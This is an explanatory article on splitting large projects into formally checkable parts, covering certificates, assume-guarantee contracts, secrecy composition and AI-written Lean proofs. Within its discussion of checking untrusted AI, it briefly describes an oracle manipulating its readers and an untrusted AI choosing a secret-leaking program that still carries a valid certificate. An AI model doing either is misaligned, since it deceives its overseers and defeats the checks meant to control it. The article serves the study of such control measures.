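# Splitting large projects into checkable parts, and what stays unchecked

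## What does it mean to split a project into checkable parts?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a program, a circuit or an argument meets a precise written requirement. The field took shape in the 1980s, and by about 2000 engineers routinely used its tools on chip designs and critical software. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to prevent harm from advanced AI, also took it up because it could let people use answers from a powerful AI they do not trust. Each answer would come with a proof, and a simple program would confirm the proof before anyone acted on the answer.

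Most of what people want from such an AI has no proof of this kind. For example, there is no such proof that a drug cures a disease or that nobody will break into a network. But engineers can divide the project, look for parts that can be proved, give those to the AI, and do the rest by ordinary means. How much this helps depends on how large the rest is and how much of the danger comes from it.

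### One small case

Suppose someone asks an AI for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, and it returns 89 and 97. A person dividing by each prime in turn would need twenty-four tries to reach 89, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The precise statement of the request is the *specification*. The pair of numbers is a *certificate*, which is data supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm that the answer meets the specification. That procedure, which here multiplies the numbers and compares the product with 8,633, is the *checker*. In this example the answer and the certificate are the same, but for a theorem the certificate is a proof. Whoever runs the checker doesn't need to know how the AI found the numbers or what it was trying to achieve.

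The check still depends on the multiplication routine, the compiler that turned it into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. Together these make up the *trusted base*, everything that must work correctly for the check to be reliable.

Factorisation can be one part of a larger project. The encryption method RSA multiplies two secret primes to make a public number, and anyone who can factor the public number can read the messages. Real public numbers have hundreds of digits, but this example uses 8,633. An archivist wants to read an old encrypted letter and divides the job into two *subtasks*: factor the public number, then decrypt the letter with the factors. That division, together with the claim that completing both subtasks is enough to read the letter, is a *decomposition*. The code that carries the factors from one program to the other and handles the file format is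 *glue*, and no certificate covers it. Joining the pieces and finding out how they behave together is *integration*.

The *residue* is everything the project's success depends on that no certificate covers. It includes the glue, the trusted base, the choice of subtasks, and the fit between their specifications and the goal. If the archivist copied the public number from the wrong key, the certificate for 89 and 97 is still correct, but the letter remains unread.

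Engineers distinguish *verification*, which shows that something meets its specification, from *validation*, which shows that the specification, or the finished product, serves the real purpose. If the request had left out the words "both greater than 1", the AI could have returned 1 and 8,633, and the checker would have accepted them. The answer would have passed verification but failed validation. Improving the checker would not have helped, because it can only compare the answer with the specification.

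In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, describes the same distinction as four levels: properties (what should always or never be true), the specification, the implementation, and reality. There is a substantial gap between each level and the next. A proof of correctness closes the gap between specification and implementation, but the gaps between properties and specification and between implementation and reality need other kinds of evidence.

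### From the proof oracle to guaranteed safe AI

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an early form of the proposal as a dialogue about oracles, meaning AIs that only answer questions. Alice proposes ever tighter restrictions, and Bob finds the flaw in each. A sealed machine on the Moon might still send signals through its own circuits. One that answers in words can manipulate its readers, and even a few bits of advice on which policy to follow could steer events. Alice ends with an AI that proves theorems chosen in advance by the people outside, stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms behind most of mathematics. The proofs go to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed, so the people outside see only a single bit. Bob concedes that "this complete system might actually work". The AI can withhold a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem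 accepted if the verifier is sound.

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) treated existing computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for one domain, which a larger AI system might query as components. They urged closer integration between these systems and theorem provers. They also warned that a flaw that is harmless while people use a component in its own domain may become dangerous inside a more general system.

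*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends the approach from theorems to useful objects. An AI would write programs, each with a proof that running it satisfies certain specifications, and secure hardware would run only programs with such proofs. The work is split into four jobs. AI can discover the algorithm, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification, while humans remain responsible for writing the specification, with AI help. The AI never writes the checker. This is practical because checking a proof is easier than finding one. A verifier for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

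The same paper gives a mathematical reason for splitting. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so a blind search for a proof of length 2*n* has about 2²ⁿ candidates to try, while a search for two proofs of length *n* has only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. With *n* = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. The saving depends on somebody already knowing the right intermediate statement, and choosing that statement means choosing how to split the proof.

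In November 2025, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates in *Provably Safe AI* for what he calls vericoding, the generation of formally verified code by AI. The rates were 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

A specification for a sorting program mentions only inputs and outputs, but "no human comes to harm" concerns what happens afterwards in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of violation. The paper's scale for world models runs from level 0, with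 no model, through black-box simulators and models audited by human experts, to safety specifications that hold in every possible world.

### What would anyone ask it?

Bob grants that the provability oracle is safe but calls it useless. He points to the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its researchers were rarely in the position of knowing exactly which theorem they wanted and lacking only the proof. The oracle would have advanced their field by perhaps a week or a month, since most of the work lay "in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Letting the AI suggest theorems would remove that bottleneck, but it would also give the AI back a rich channel for influencing its users, so who picks the subtasks affects safety.

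In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei restate the complaint as an open problem. They write that nobody has stated a plan for saving the world using only an oracle with a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. Building only such oracles would not be a plan either, because humanity cannot coordinate on one kind of AI indefinitely, and the oracle has no obvious use that would stop others from building other kinds.

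Alice's example of a question for the oracle was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. On November 21, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step. No human has read the whole proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

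So the mechanism works at a scale no reader could match. Experts still had to make sure that the theorem proved in Lean was the intended one, as Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. That job is short compared with checking 17 million lines. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) bases its case for formal methods on this imbalance, with a human checking the short, readable part of an argument and a machine checking the long, mechanical part.

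Bob's objection still holds. The Riemann hypothesis already had a finished specification, because mathematicians had agreed for well over a century on what it states. Few engineering projects start with a finished specification.

Some people have tried to answer him with lists. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers twenty uses, among them an encryption scheme safe against quantum computers, an optimal AI chip, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and a proof or disproof of the existence of God. The imagined oracle accepts problems in ordinary mathematical prose and formalises them itself. Commenters objected that a theorem prover needs formal input, and that most of the twenty uses could not be stated formally. The list's author estimated that two or three were practical with systems likely to exist before superhuman AI arrives, and said the list was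 meant to refute the claim that provers would not help at all.

Tegmark and Omohundro give a more sober list, which includes login security, blockchains, privacy protocols and the control of critical infrastructure. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the research plan of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is similarly sober and lists dozens of candidates, from compilers to the control of water works. Nearly everything on these lists is a component or a property of a component. Yudkowsky's objection, as he first put it, therefore still holds, since nobody has produced a plan made of theorems alone. The objection does not rule out the more modest hope that certified components could handle a good part of a plan that people otherwise pursue by ordinary means.

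### A chip, a cure and a secure network

Engineers at a company developing a new processor can prove that the circuit design carries out each instruction exactly as the published instruction set defines it. They can also prove that the caches, small fast memories beside each core, never leave two cores working from conflicting copies of the same data. Both proofs cover the digital design but not the physical chips that customers receive. In the "Rowhammer" attack, a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows, even though the digital logic contains no mistake. Omohundro raises this case in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI*, a list of proposed projects, and suggests that a full remedy would probably need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetics and materials. Proofs about circuits also can't establish whether the processor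 is fast and cheap enough for anyone to buy.

A firm looking for a cure can certify the statistics of its clinical trial. Under stated assumptions, it can prove that by following its planned rule it will declare a worthless drug effective at most one time in twenty. It can also certify the controller of the vessel in which cells produce the drug, by proving that the temperature stays within limits for every behaviour that the model of the vessel allows. But nobody can state the goal itself, that patients recover without serious harm, in terms that a checker could evaluate, because too little is known about human biology. Hatfield-Dodds points out that the function of a large part of human RNA is still unknown. The trial will yield evidence about the drug, with error bars, and the statistical certificate covers only how the firm interprets that evidence.

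One part of a secure network is the firewall. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) names a formally verified firewall as the programme's leading idea for a demonstration. It would protect connections over the open internet between systems such as power grids and water systems. Another part is the login system. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who has talked an employee out of a password has valid credentials, so a proof that the system meets this specification would still hold when the thief logs in. Whether the network is secure also depends on people, configuration and methods of attack that nobody has yet described. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) compares the defences as a whole to Swiss cheese, since they still have holes even if one module is solid.

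In all three cases, somebody also has to show how the parts combine. Proofs about the parts combine into a proof about the whole only under particular rules, and only if the whole has its own formal specification.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The 2024 framework calls for a model of the world itself, so that proofs can cover more of what would otherwise stay unchecked. Hatfield-Dodds, who supports formal verification as one tool among several and declined an offer to co-author the framework paper, thinks this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. Other critics point out that engineers can prove a Mars lander's software is free of certain bugs, but the proof doesn't cover parachutes, dust or a defective transistor. They add that even a good model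 needs measurements of the starting conditions, and that a buyer needs some way to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee in proportion. Second, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to success, while a defender needs one that covers every route.

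They also quantify the uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand. The formula is sound, but engineers still have to justify ε by measurement and judgement.

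Defenders have since replied to the critics, mainly by arguing that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be vague, but it can still support a proof that nothing melts. They also propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. They recommend the approach for power grids and supply chains but concede that it suits chatbots poorly.

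The two sides were arguing about different specifications for DNA synthesis machines. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving each sequence harmless to humans, and said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defenders later described a machine that provably makes only sequences on an approved list. Engineers might well build that, but the board that draws up the list would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and the proof would not cover that judgment.

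Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the idea as a compact test of the whole approach and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it would not succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless a formally verified design and at least three manufactured locks exist by the end of 2026. If they do, expert lock-pickers have until the end of 2027 to defeat the locks. Goldhaber later put his own chances below 10% because no relevant project had started. A loss for that reason would be stronger evidence of how few people are attempting such proofs than of whether the proofs are possible.

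ARIA's programme has meanwhile turned to easier goals. In 2024 the hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann writes, timely international agreement had become less likely, and the first applications would be in cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and earlier projects had shown that verified components withstand attack. According to the plan, trust also "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the search for proofs. If that is right, better provers will reduce the work needed to produce certificates, and people will mainly need to examine what the certificates don't cover.

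### The most that certificates can remove

A simple calculation sets a limit on the benefit. Suppose a project can expect *N* failures, and a share *f* of them begins in parts that certificates could cover. Perfect certification prevents all of those, *fN* in number, and does nothing about the others. What remains is

*N* − *fN* = (1 − *f*)*N*.

With *f* = 0.6, ten expected failures become four. A better prover or checker cannot lower that figure, and cutting failures tenfold would require *f* to be at least 0.9. Savings are limited in the same way: if the certifiable work makes up 60% of a project's cost and an AI does it for free, the project still costs 40% of what it did. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program can speed up when only part of it can run in parallel.

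The formula weights all failures equally. If some are far worse than others, *f* should be the share of expected harm. The formula also assumes that certifying some parts leaves the rest unchanged, which could be wrong in either direction. Engineers who no longer have to hunt for bugs may examine the requirements more closely, or they may see so many certificates that they decide they don't need to.

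Deliberate attacks violate the assumption more seriously. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picker's maxim that security is only as good as its weakest link. If an owner bricks up six of a building's ten unlocked doors, accidental intrusions may fall by 60%, but a burglar can still use one of the other four. So 1 − *f* is an optimistic estimate of what remains against an intelligent adversary.

We also can't determine *f* from the design. A team might certify 95% of its code and still have an *f* of 0.3 if most of its failures start in misunderstood requirements. Estimating *f* requires records of where failures in real projects began.

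## When do proofs about the parts add up to a proof about the whole?

Some failures come from how two parts interact, even when each part meets its own specification. Certificates can prevent these failures too, but the rules for combining proofs have conditions that are easy to miss. For some properties, such as secrecy, the usual rules do not work.

### Contracts

Each part works only in some environments, so its specification has to state what it needs from its environment. An *assume-guarantee contract* consists of an assumption *A* about the environment and a guarantee *G* about the part. The part meets the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* holds, so the contract allows the part to do anything when *A* is false.

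Take a digital thermometer built from a power supply and a sensor:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The mains voltage is between 220 and 240 volts | The output is between 4.9 and 5.1 volts |
| Sensor | The input is between 4.5 and 5.5 volts | The reading is within half a degree of the temperature at the sensor's casing |

Engineers first prove each part's contract without looking inside the other part. Then they try to *discharge* each assumption, which means showing that something else makes it true. The supply's guarantee discharges the sensor's assumption, since every voltage between 4.9 and 5.1 also lies between 4.5 and 5.5. Nothing in the thermometer controls the mains, so the supply's assumption becomes the assumption of the whole thermometer. The thermometer's contract is then that if the mains voltage is between 220 and 240 volts, the reading is within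 half a degree. Whoever installs the thermometer has to find out whether the mains stays in that range.

In set notation, a *behaviour* is a complete record of one run, and *A* and *G* are sets of behaviours. Theorists add to *G* every behaviour outside *A*, since the part meets its contract there anyway. Two contracts (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂) then combine into a single contract with

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ and *A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (not *G*).

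The term "not *G*" covers behaviours that cannot occur while both parts meet their contracts, so the whole doesn't have to assume anything that the parts already guarantee each other. In the thermometer example, the term removes the condition on the sensor's input and leaves the condition on the mains.

A manufacturer can also swap one part for another without repeating the whole proof, provided that the new part assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. This lets different companies build the parts independently. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues describe this as the main purpose of contracts. They cite a 2008 market survey in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late, against 30% of architecture and specification tasks. They write that a recurrent reason for expensive rework between companies is that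 suppliers get too little information about the conditions of use, such as possible interference through shared resources. Contracts require both sides to write these conditions down, so a mismatch shows up before anyone builds the parts.

But a contract covers only the quantities named in it, and none of the thermometer's contracts include heat. If the supply warms the sensor's casing by three degrees, both parts and the whole thermometer still meet their contracts, but the owner gets the wrong temperature for the room.

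### When assumptions run in a circle

Suppose the engineers now notice that the supply holds its voltage only while the sensor draws at most 100 milliamps, so they add that limit to the supply's assumption. The sensor draws less than 100 milliamps, but only while its input is between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. Each part's guarantee now satisfies the other part's assumption, and the proof seems complete.

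This reasoning is invalid. Suppose that from the moment the thermometer is switched on, the voltage is 3 volts and the sensor draws 300 milliamps. The supply and the sensor each meet their contract because each one's assumption is false, so both certificates are correct even though the thermometer never works.

One repair is to remove the circle. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) shows exactly when this is necessary for networks of controllers whose overall goal is for every part to meet its own goal. With contracts of the form "if *A*, then *G*", the split is correct if and only if each part's specified behaviour satisfies what its neighbours assume about it and the dependencies between parts do not form a cycle. A dependency counts only if the neighbour can violate the assumption.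 A fuse that makes it impossible for the sensor to draw more than 100 milliamps would therefore break the cycle. Treating the supply and the sensor as one part would also break it, but would make the proof larger. Small parts are easier to analyse, but the designer of each one has to allow for more uncertainty about its neighbours, so the finished system is more cautious than it needs to be.

The other repair keeps the circle and strengthens the contracts. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) require each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Both guarantees must therefore hold unconditionally at the first step. If both guarantees have held through step *n*, so have both assumptions, which means both guarantees hold at step *n* + 1. By induction, both always hold. For the thermometer, this means proving that the voltage and the current start within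 their limits and that neither part is ever the first to leave them.

The induction works only for *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens, because they fail at a definite moment. It doesn't work for *liveness properties*, which state that something good eventually happens. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two processes. One keeps copying the variable *d* into *c*, the other keeps copying *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable is 0, so together they keep both at 0 forever. Each process also guarantees that its own variable eventually equals 1 if the other variable eventually does. Both contracts hold, but neither variable ever becomes 1. The induction fails here because there is no particular step at which either process breaks its guarantee.

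Chip designers have run into the same problem. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, describe a simplified version of a real design in which a "master" module receives responses from a "slave" module. Each module holds read and write responses in a single two-place queue and handles them in order. The master must eventually accept every write response. The slave, once it has sent the first half of a read response, must eventually send the second half. The master's queue can fill up with the first half of a read response and one write response. The master then can't accept another write response until the second half of the read arrives, but that second half is stuck behind another write response in the slave's queue, so neither module can ever proceed.

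The real modules were too large to check together, so the engineers checked each one while assuming that the other would meet its requirement. Both checks passed. On the simplified design, checking the two modules together reveals the deadlock immediately. Applying a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan also reveals it. The rule requires engineers to order the properties to avoid circular arguments, and every attempt to apply it to this design includes a check that fails. A simpler remedy is to replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. At least one module then fails its check, whatever deadlines the engineers choose. For example, if the master's deadline is 8 clock cycles, the slave fails when its own deadline is 11 cycles or fewer, and the master fails when the slave's deadline is 10 or more.

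The same engineers found two ways in which the checking software can undermine a sound argument. A 2009 revision of the language in which they write properties changed the meaning of a common expression for "*b* eventually follows *a*", making it true of every design, and the tools typically gave no warning. Some tools also discard any run that cannot continue without violating an assumption. In one example, a module tries to remove an item from an empty queue. This wraps a counter round from 0 to 15, which breaks the neighbour's "no overflow" assumption one cycle later. The tool discards every run that contains the bug and then reports the property as proved. Both problems lie in the trusted base, and the certificates would not reveal them.

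Maier (2003), in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete*, proved that a sound rule for circular arguments, meaning one that never yields a false conclusion, must fail to prove some true ones. Engineers who use sound rules will therefore sometimes have to redesign a system, or prove a larger piece of it at once, even though the original split was correct.

Lamport came to doubt that splitting along component boundaries was usually worth the trouble. In *Composition* (1998) he argued that it can only increase the total work of a proof, because somebody has to invent the assumptions and show that they fit. He made exceptions for components that will go into several systems and for pieces small enough for a computer to check automatically. If AI makes proofs much easier to write, far more pieces will qualify for the second exception. Programs can also help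 find the assumptions. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents rules built around a "bridge formula", a statement that serves as the guarantee of one part and the assumption of another. Lamport also warned that a proof "cannot detect errors in omitted details", which is true no matter who writes it.

### Why secrecy is different

An inspector can decide whether a thermometer met its contract by looking at the record of a single run. Computer scientists call such a requirement a *trace property* and define it mathematically as a set of acceptable runs. Checking secrecy, however, requires comparing runs. If a program that knows a secret bit prints a 1, the inspector can't tell from the printout alone whether the program leaked anything, because that depends on what it could have printed if the secret had been different.

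*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a whole set of runs. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Hyperproperties include secrecy and service agreements, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs.

For trace properties, a programmer can safely narrow a specification by writing a program that produces only some of the permitted runs, provided every permitted run is acceptable. Narrowing can break secrecy, however. Suppose a specification permits a program to print either 0 or 1, whatever the secret bit *x* is. A program that chooses by coin toss reveals nothing about *x*. A program that always prints *x* also meets the specification in every run, but it reveals the secret. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, used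 an argument of this kind to prove that such security requirements are not trace properties and that Abadi and Lamport's rules therefore do not apply to them. This matters for untrusted AI, because an AI that wrote the program could choose the leaking version and still supply a valid certificate that every run was permitted.

Parts can also each keep a secret on their own but reveal it together. Let *x* be a secret bit and *k* a random bit from a fair coin. One part prints *x* XOR *k*, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Another part prints *k*.

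| *x* | *k* | First part prints *x* XOR *k* | Second part prints *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one part of a system outputs *x* XOR *k* and another outputs *k*, where *x* is a secret bit and *k* is a random bit. Each output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever *x* is, so engineers could correctly prove that each output alone reveals nothing about *x*. But anyone who sees both outputs can work out *x*, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. This happens because the two outputs share the bit *k*, which neither proof needs to mention.

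Security researchers met this problem in the 1980s while designing computers for users with different clearances. They wanted *noninterference*, which means that nothing a high-clearance user does affects what a low-clearance user sees. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined whether such requirements still hold when engineers connect secure systems. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a stricter requirement, *restrictiveness*, that does still hold, so connecting restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system.

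McLean then compared several secrecy requirements under different kinds of connection. They generally survive when two independent systems run side by side, but the two parts in the XOR example are dependent because they share a bit. The requirements also tend to survive when one system feeds its output into another. With feedback, where the second system's output returns to the first, several can fail, including a version of noninterference for systems that behave unpredictably. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference survives whenever there is no feedback and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback.

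McLean also proposed a simple requirement, *separability*, that still holds for the whole even when the parts are connected in a feedback loop. Every possible history of high-clearance activity must be compatible with every possible history of low-clearance activity. The drawback is that low-clearance activity cannot influence the high-clearance side either, so the system cannot, for instance, send a security officer a log of ordinary users' actions over a high-clearance channel.

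### Composition at a known price

*Differential privacy* is a requirement on published statistics for which the cost of combining parts is known exactly enough to budget for. The publisher adds random noise to each result. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

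With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. If the publisher answers two queries with fresh noise each time, the two factors multiply, so the values of ε add. After 100 queries at 0.1 each, the total is at most 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and gives people almost no protection. If a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails is acceptable, a more refined theorem lowers the total to about 6.3, a factor of about 550.

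The addition rule requires fresh noise for each query, for the same reason that the XOR example goes wrong. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with a disease, then the same number leaving out one named patient, and adds the same noise to both. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels the noise and reveals whether that patient has the disease. The hospital also has to count every query on the same data, including those that other departments answered, and a certificate for one query can't show that anyone is doing this.

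Cryptographers have a condition that removes the need for such a budget, though it is hard to meet. In the framework of *universal composability*, which Ran Canetti published in 2001, a designer first describes an ideal service. For a sealed-bid auction, this might be an honest clerk who collects the bids and opens them all at once. The designer must then prove that any attack on the real protocol has a counterpart against the ideal service, and that an outside observer could not tell the two situations apart, even if the observer chose everyone's inputs, saw all the outputs and communicated with the attacker throughout. A protocol that meets this condition can replace the ideal service in any larger system, and the larger system's security proof remains valid, except for a negligible chance of failure.

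Many protocols cannot meet the standard of universal composability without outside help. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties cannot build even the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope to this standard just by exchanging messages. They also need something both can trust, such as a public random string that neither chose. The basic theorem also assumes that separate protocols share no secret data, such as keys, so designers who reuse a key must prove separately that the reuse is harmless. Universal composability gives unusually strong assurance about the joins between parts, but it adds the source of the random string to the trusted base.

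### Adding up small chances of failure

When certificates give probabilities instead of certainties, the simplest rule for combining them is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For 1,000 parts that each fail with probability 1 in 100,000,

P(at least one part fails) ≤ 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1%.

The union bound holds whether or not the parts are independent. If they are, the exact figure is about 0.995%, and if they always fail together, it is 0.001%. The bound is therefore much safer than multiplying failure probabilities, as engineers do for backup systems. Multiplying gives far too low a figure if a common cause can disable the main system and its backup together.

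If the 1-in-100,000 figures come from contracts, they hold only while the contracts' assumptions hold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the environment violates an assumption, for instance because the mains voltage leaves its range. The bound for the whole is then 6%, and better certificates for the parts cannot bring it below 5%.

The sum also includes only specified failures, so it leaves out violations of requirements that nobody wrote down and accidents in which every part works as intended. In the XOR example, both parts are certain to meet their specifications, so the union bound gives a failure probability of zero, even though anyone who reads both outputs learns the secret.

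## How well does splitting work for large mathematical proofs?

Mathematical proofs are easier to split than thermometers or security protocols, because they don't have to allow for outside factors such as mains voltage or eavesdroppers, and a program can check how the parts fit together as strictly as it checks the parts themselves. Mathematicians have therefore used splitting extensively, and in 2026 AI agents wrote proofs millions of lines long.

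### How a program checks the joins

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AIs write proofs in a formal language. Its *kernel* is a comparatively small component that checks whether a proof is valid. In Lean, every statement is a "type", which describes a kind of expression, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. For example, if *f* is a proof of "*A* implies *B*" and *a* is a proof of *A*, then *f* applied to *a* is a proof of *B*. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it by name.

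Large projects usually start from a *blueprint*, a document that breaks the argument into definitions and lemmas (intermediate theorems) and shows which depend on which. The result is a graph that ends in the *root statement*, the single claim that everything else is there to establish. A blueprint for Euclid's theorem about primes might contain four items:

- **Definition.** A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself.
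- **Lemma 1.** Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
- **Lemma 2.** If *d* divides both *M* and *M* + 1, then *d* = 1.
- **Root.** For every positive whole number *N*, there is a prime larger than *N*.

To prove the root, let *M* be the product of all the numbers from 1 to *N*. By Lemma 1, some prime *p* divides *M* + 1. This prime must be greater than *N*, because otherwise it would also divide *M*, and by Lemma 2 it would equal 1, which is not prime. Three people can write the three proofs at the same time, because Lean lets the person proving the root use the lemmas before anyone has proved them. The word "sorry" marks each gap, and the root is proved only when no gaps remain beneath it.

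Suppose an untrusted AI chooses the lemmas. It might leave "greater than 1" out of Lemma 1. The lemma would then be false, because 1 has no prime divisor, and nobody could prove it. If the AI chooses a true lemma that doesn't help, the proof of the root fails. The AI also can't prove two lemmas from each other, because a proof can use only theorems the kernel has already accepted. These mistakes waste time, but none produces a false root.

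The kernel can't check whether the definitions used in the root statement have their intended meaning. If the AI defined "prime" to mean "odd number", the kernel would accept an easy proof of the root statement, but the statement would no longer be about primes. People therefore have to read the root statement and every definition it relies on, but they can leave the lemmas to the kernel.

### Blueprints by people, and without them

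The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computation that the referees said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014 using two proof assistants. The team translated one key statement from one assistant to the other by hand, and neither assistant's kernel could check that translation.

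In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't fully sure of the argument. The project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in 2022. In 2023 volunteers took about three weeks to formalise a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers with unusually few distinct sums. A blueprint, which breaks a proof into lemmas, let contributors prove a single lemma without following the whole argument.

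In early 2026 AI took over more of this work. Maryna Viazovska had found the densest packing of spheres in 8 dimensions in 2016, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. A human team wrote a blueprint for the 8-dimensional proof and began formalising it, and Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., completed the formalisation. Gauss had no blueprint for 24 dimensions, so it had to split the published proof into parts itself.

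### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). His 1993 version contained an error that he needed Richard Taylor's help to repair. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise a more modern proof since 2024.

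In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised the older proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and the only mathematics humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Humans also gave the agents occasional instructions about priorities, such as getting a theorem by Barry Mazur "done soon".

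The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that solved the problem.

That platform, Prove2Me, keeps all the theorem statements in one shared graph. Each node, or "card", holds one statement and, once an agent has supplied it, the proof. Agents that lose track can check the graph to see what is still open. Statements and proofs are in separate files, which speeds up compilation. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language so that agents can find existing results. The Next Web concluded that the same model had failed without the platform and then succeeded with it, with no other changes. But Anthropic reported no controlled comparison,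 so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the graph.

Before working on a card, the agents usually had others check that its statement was true. On the last morning, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Two days earlier, agents had corrected a false statement and finished that branch of the proof less than three hours after finding the error. These reviews saved much effort, but the result would have been just as reliable without them, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

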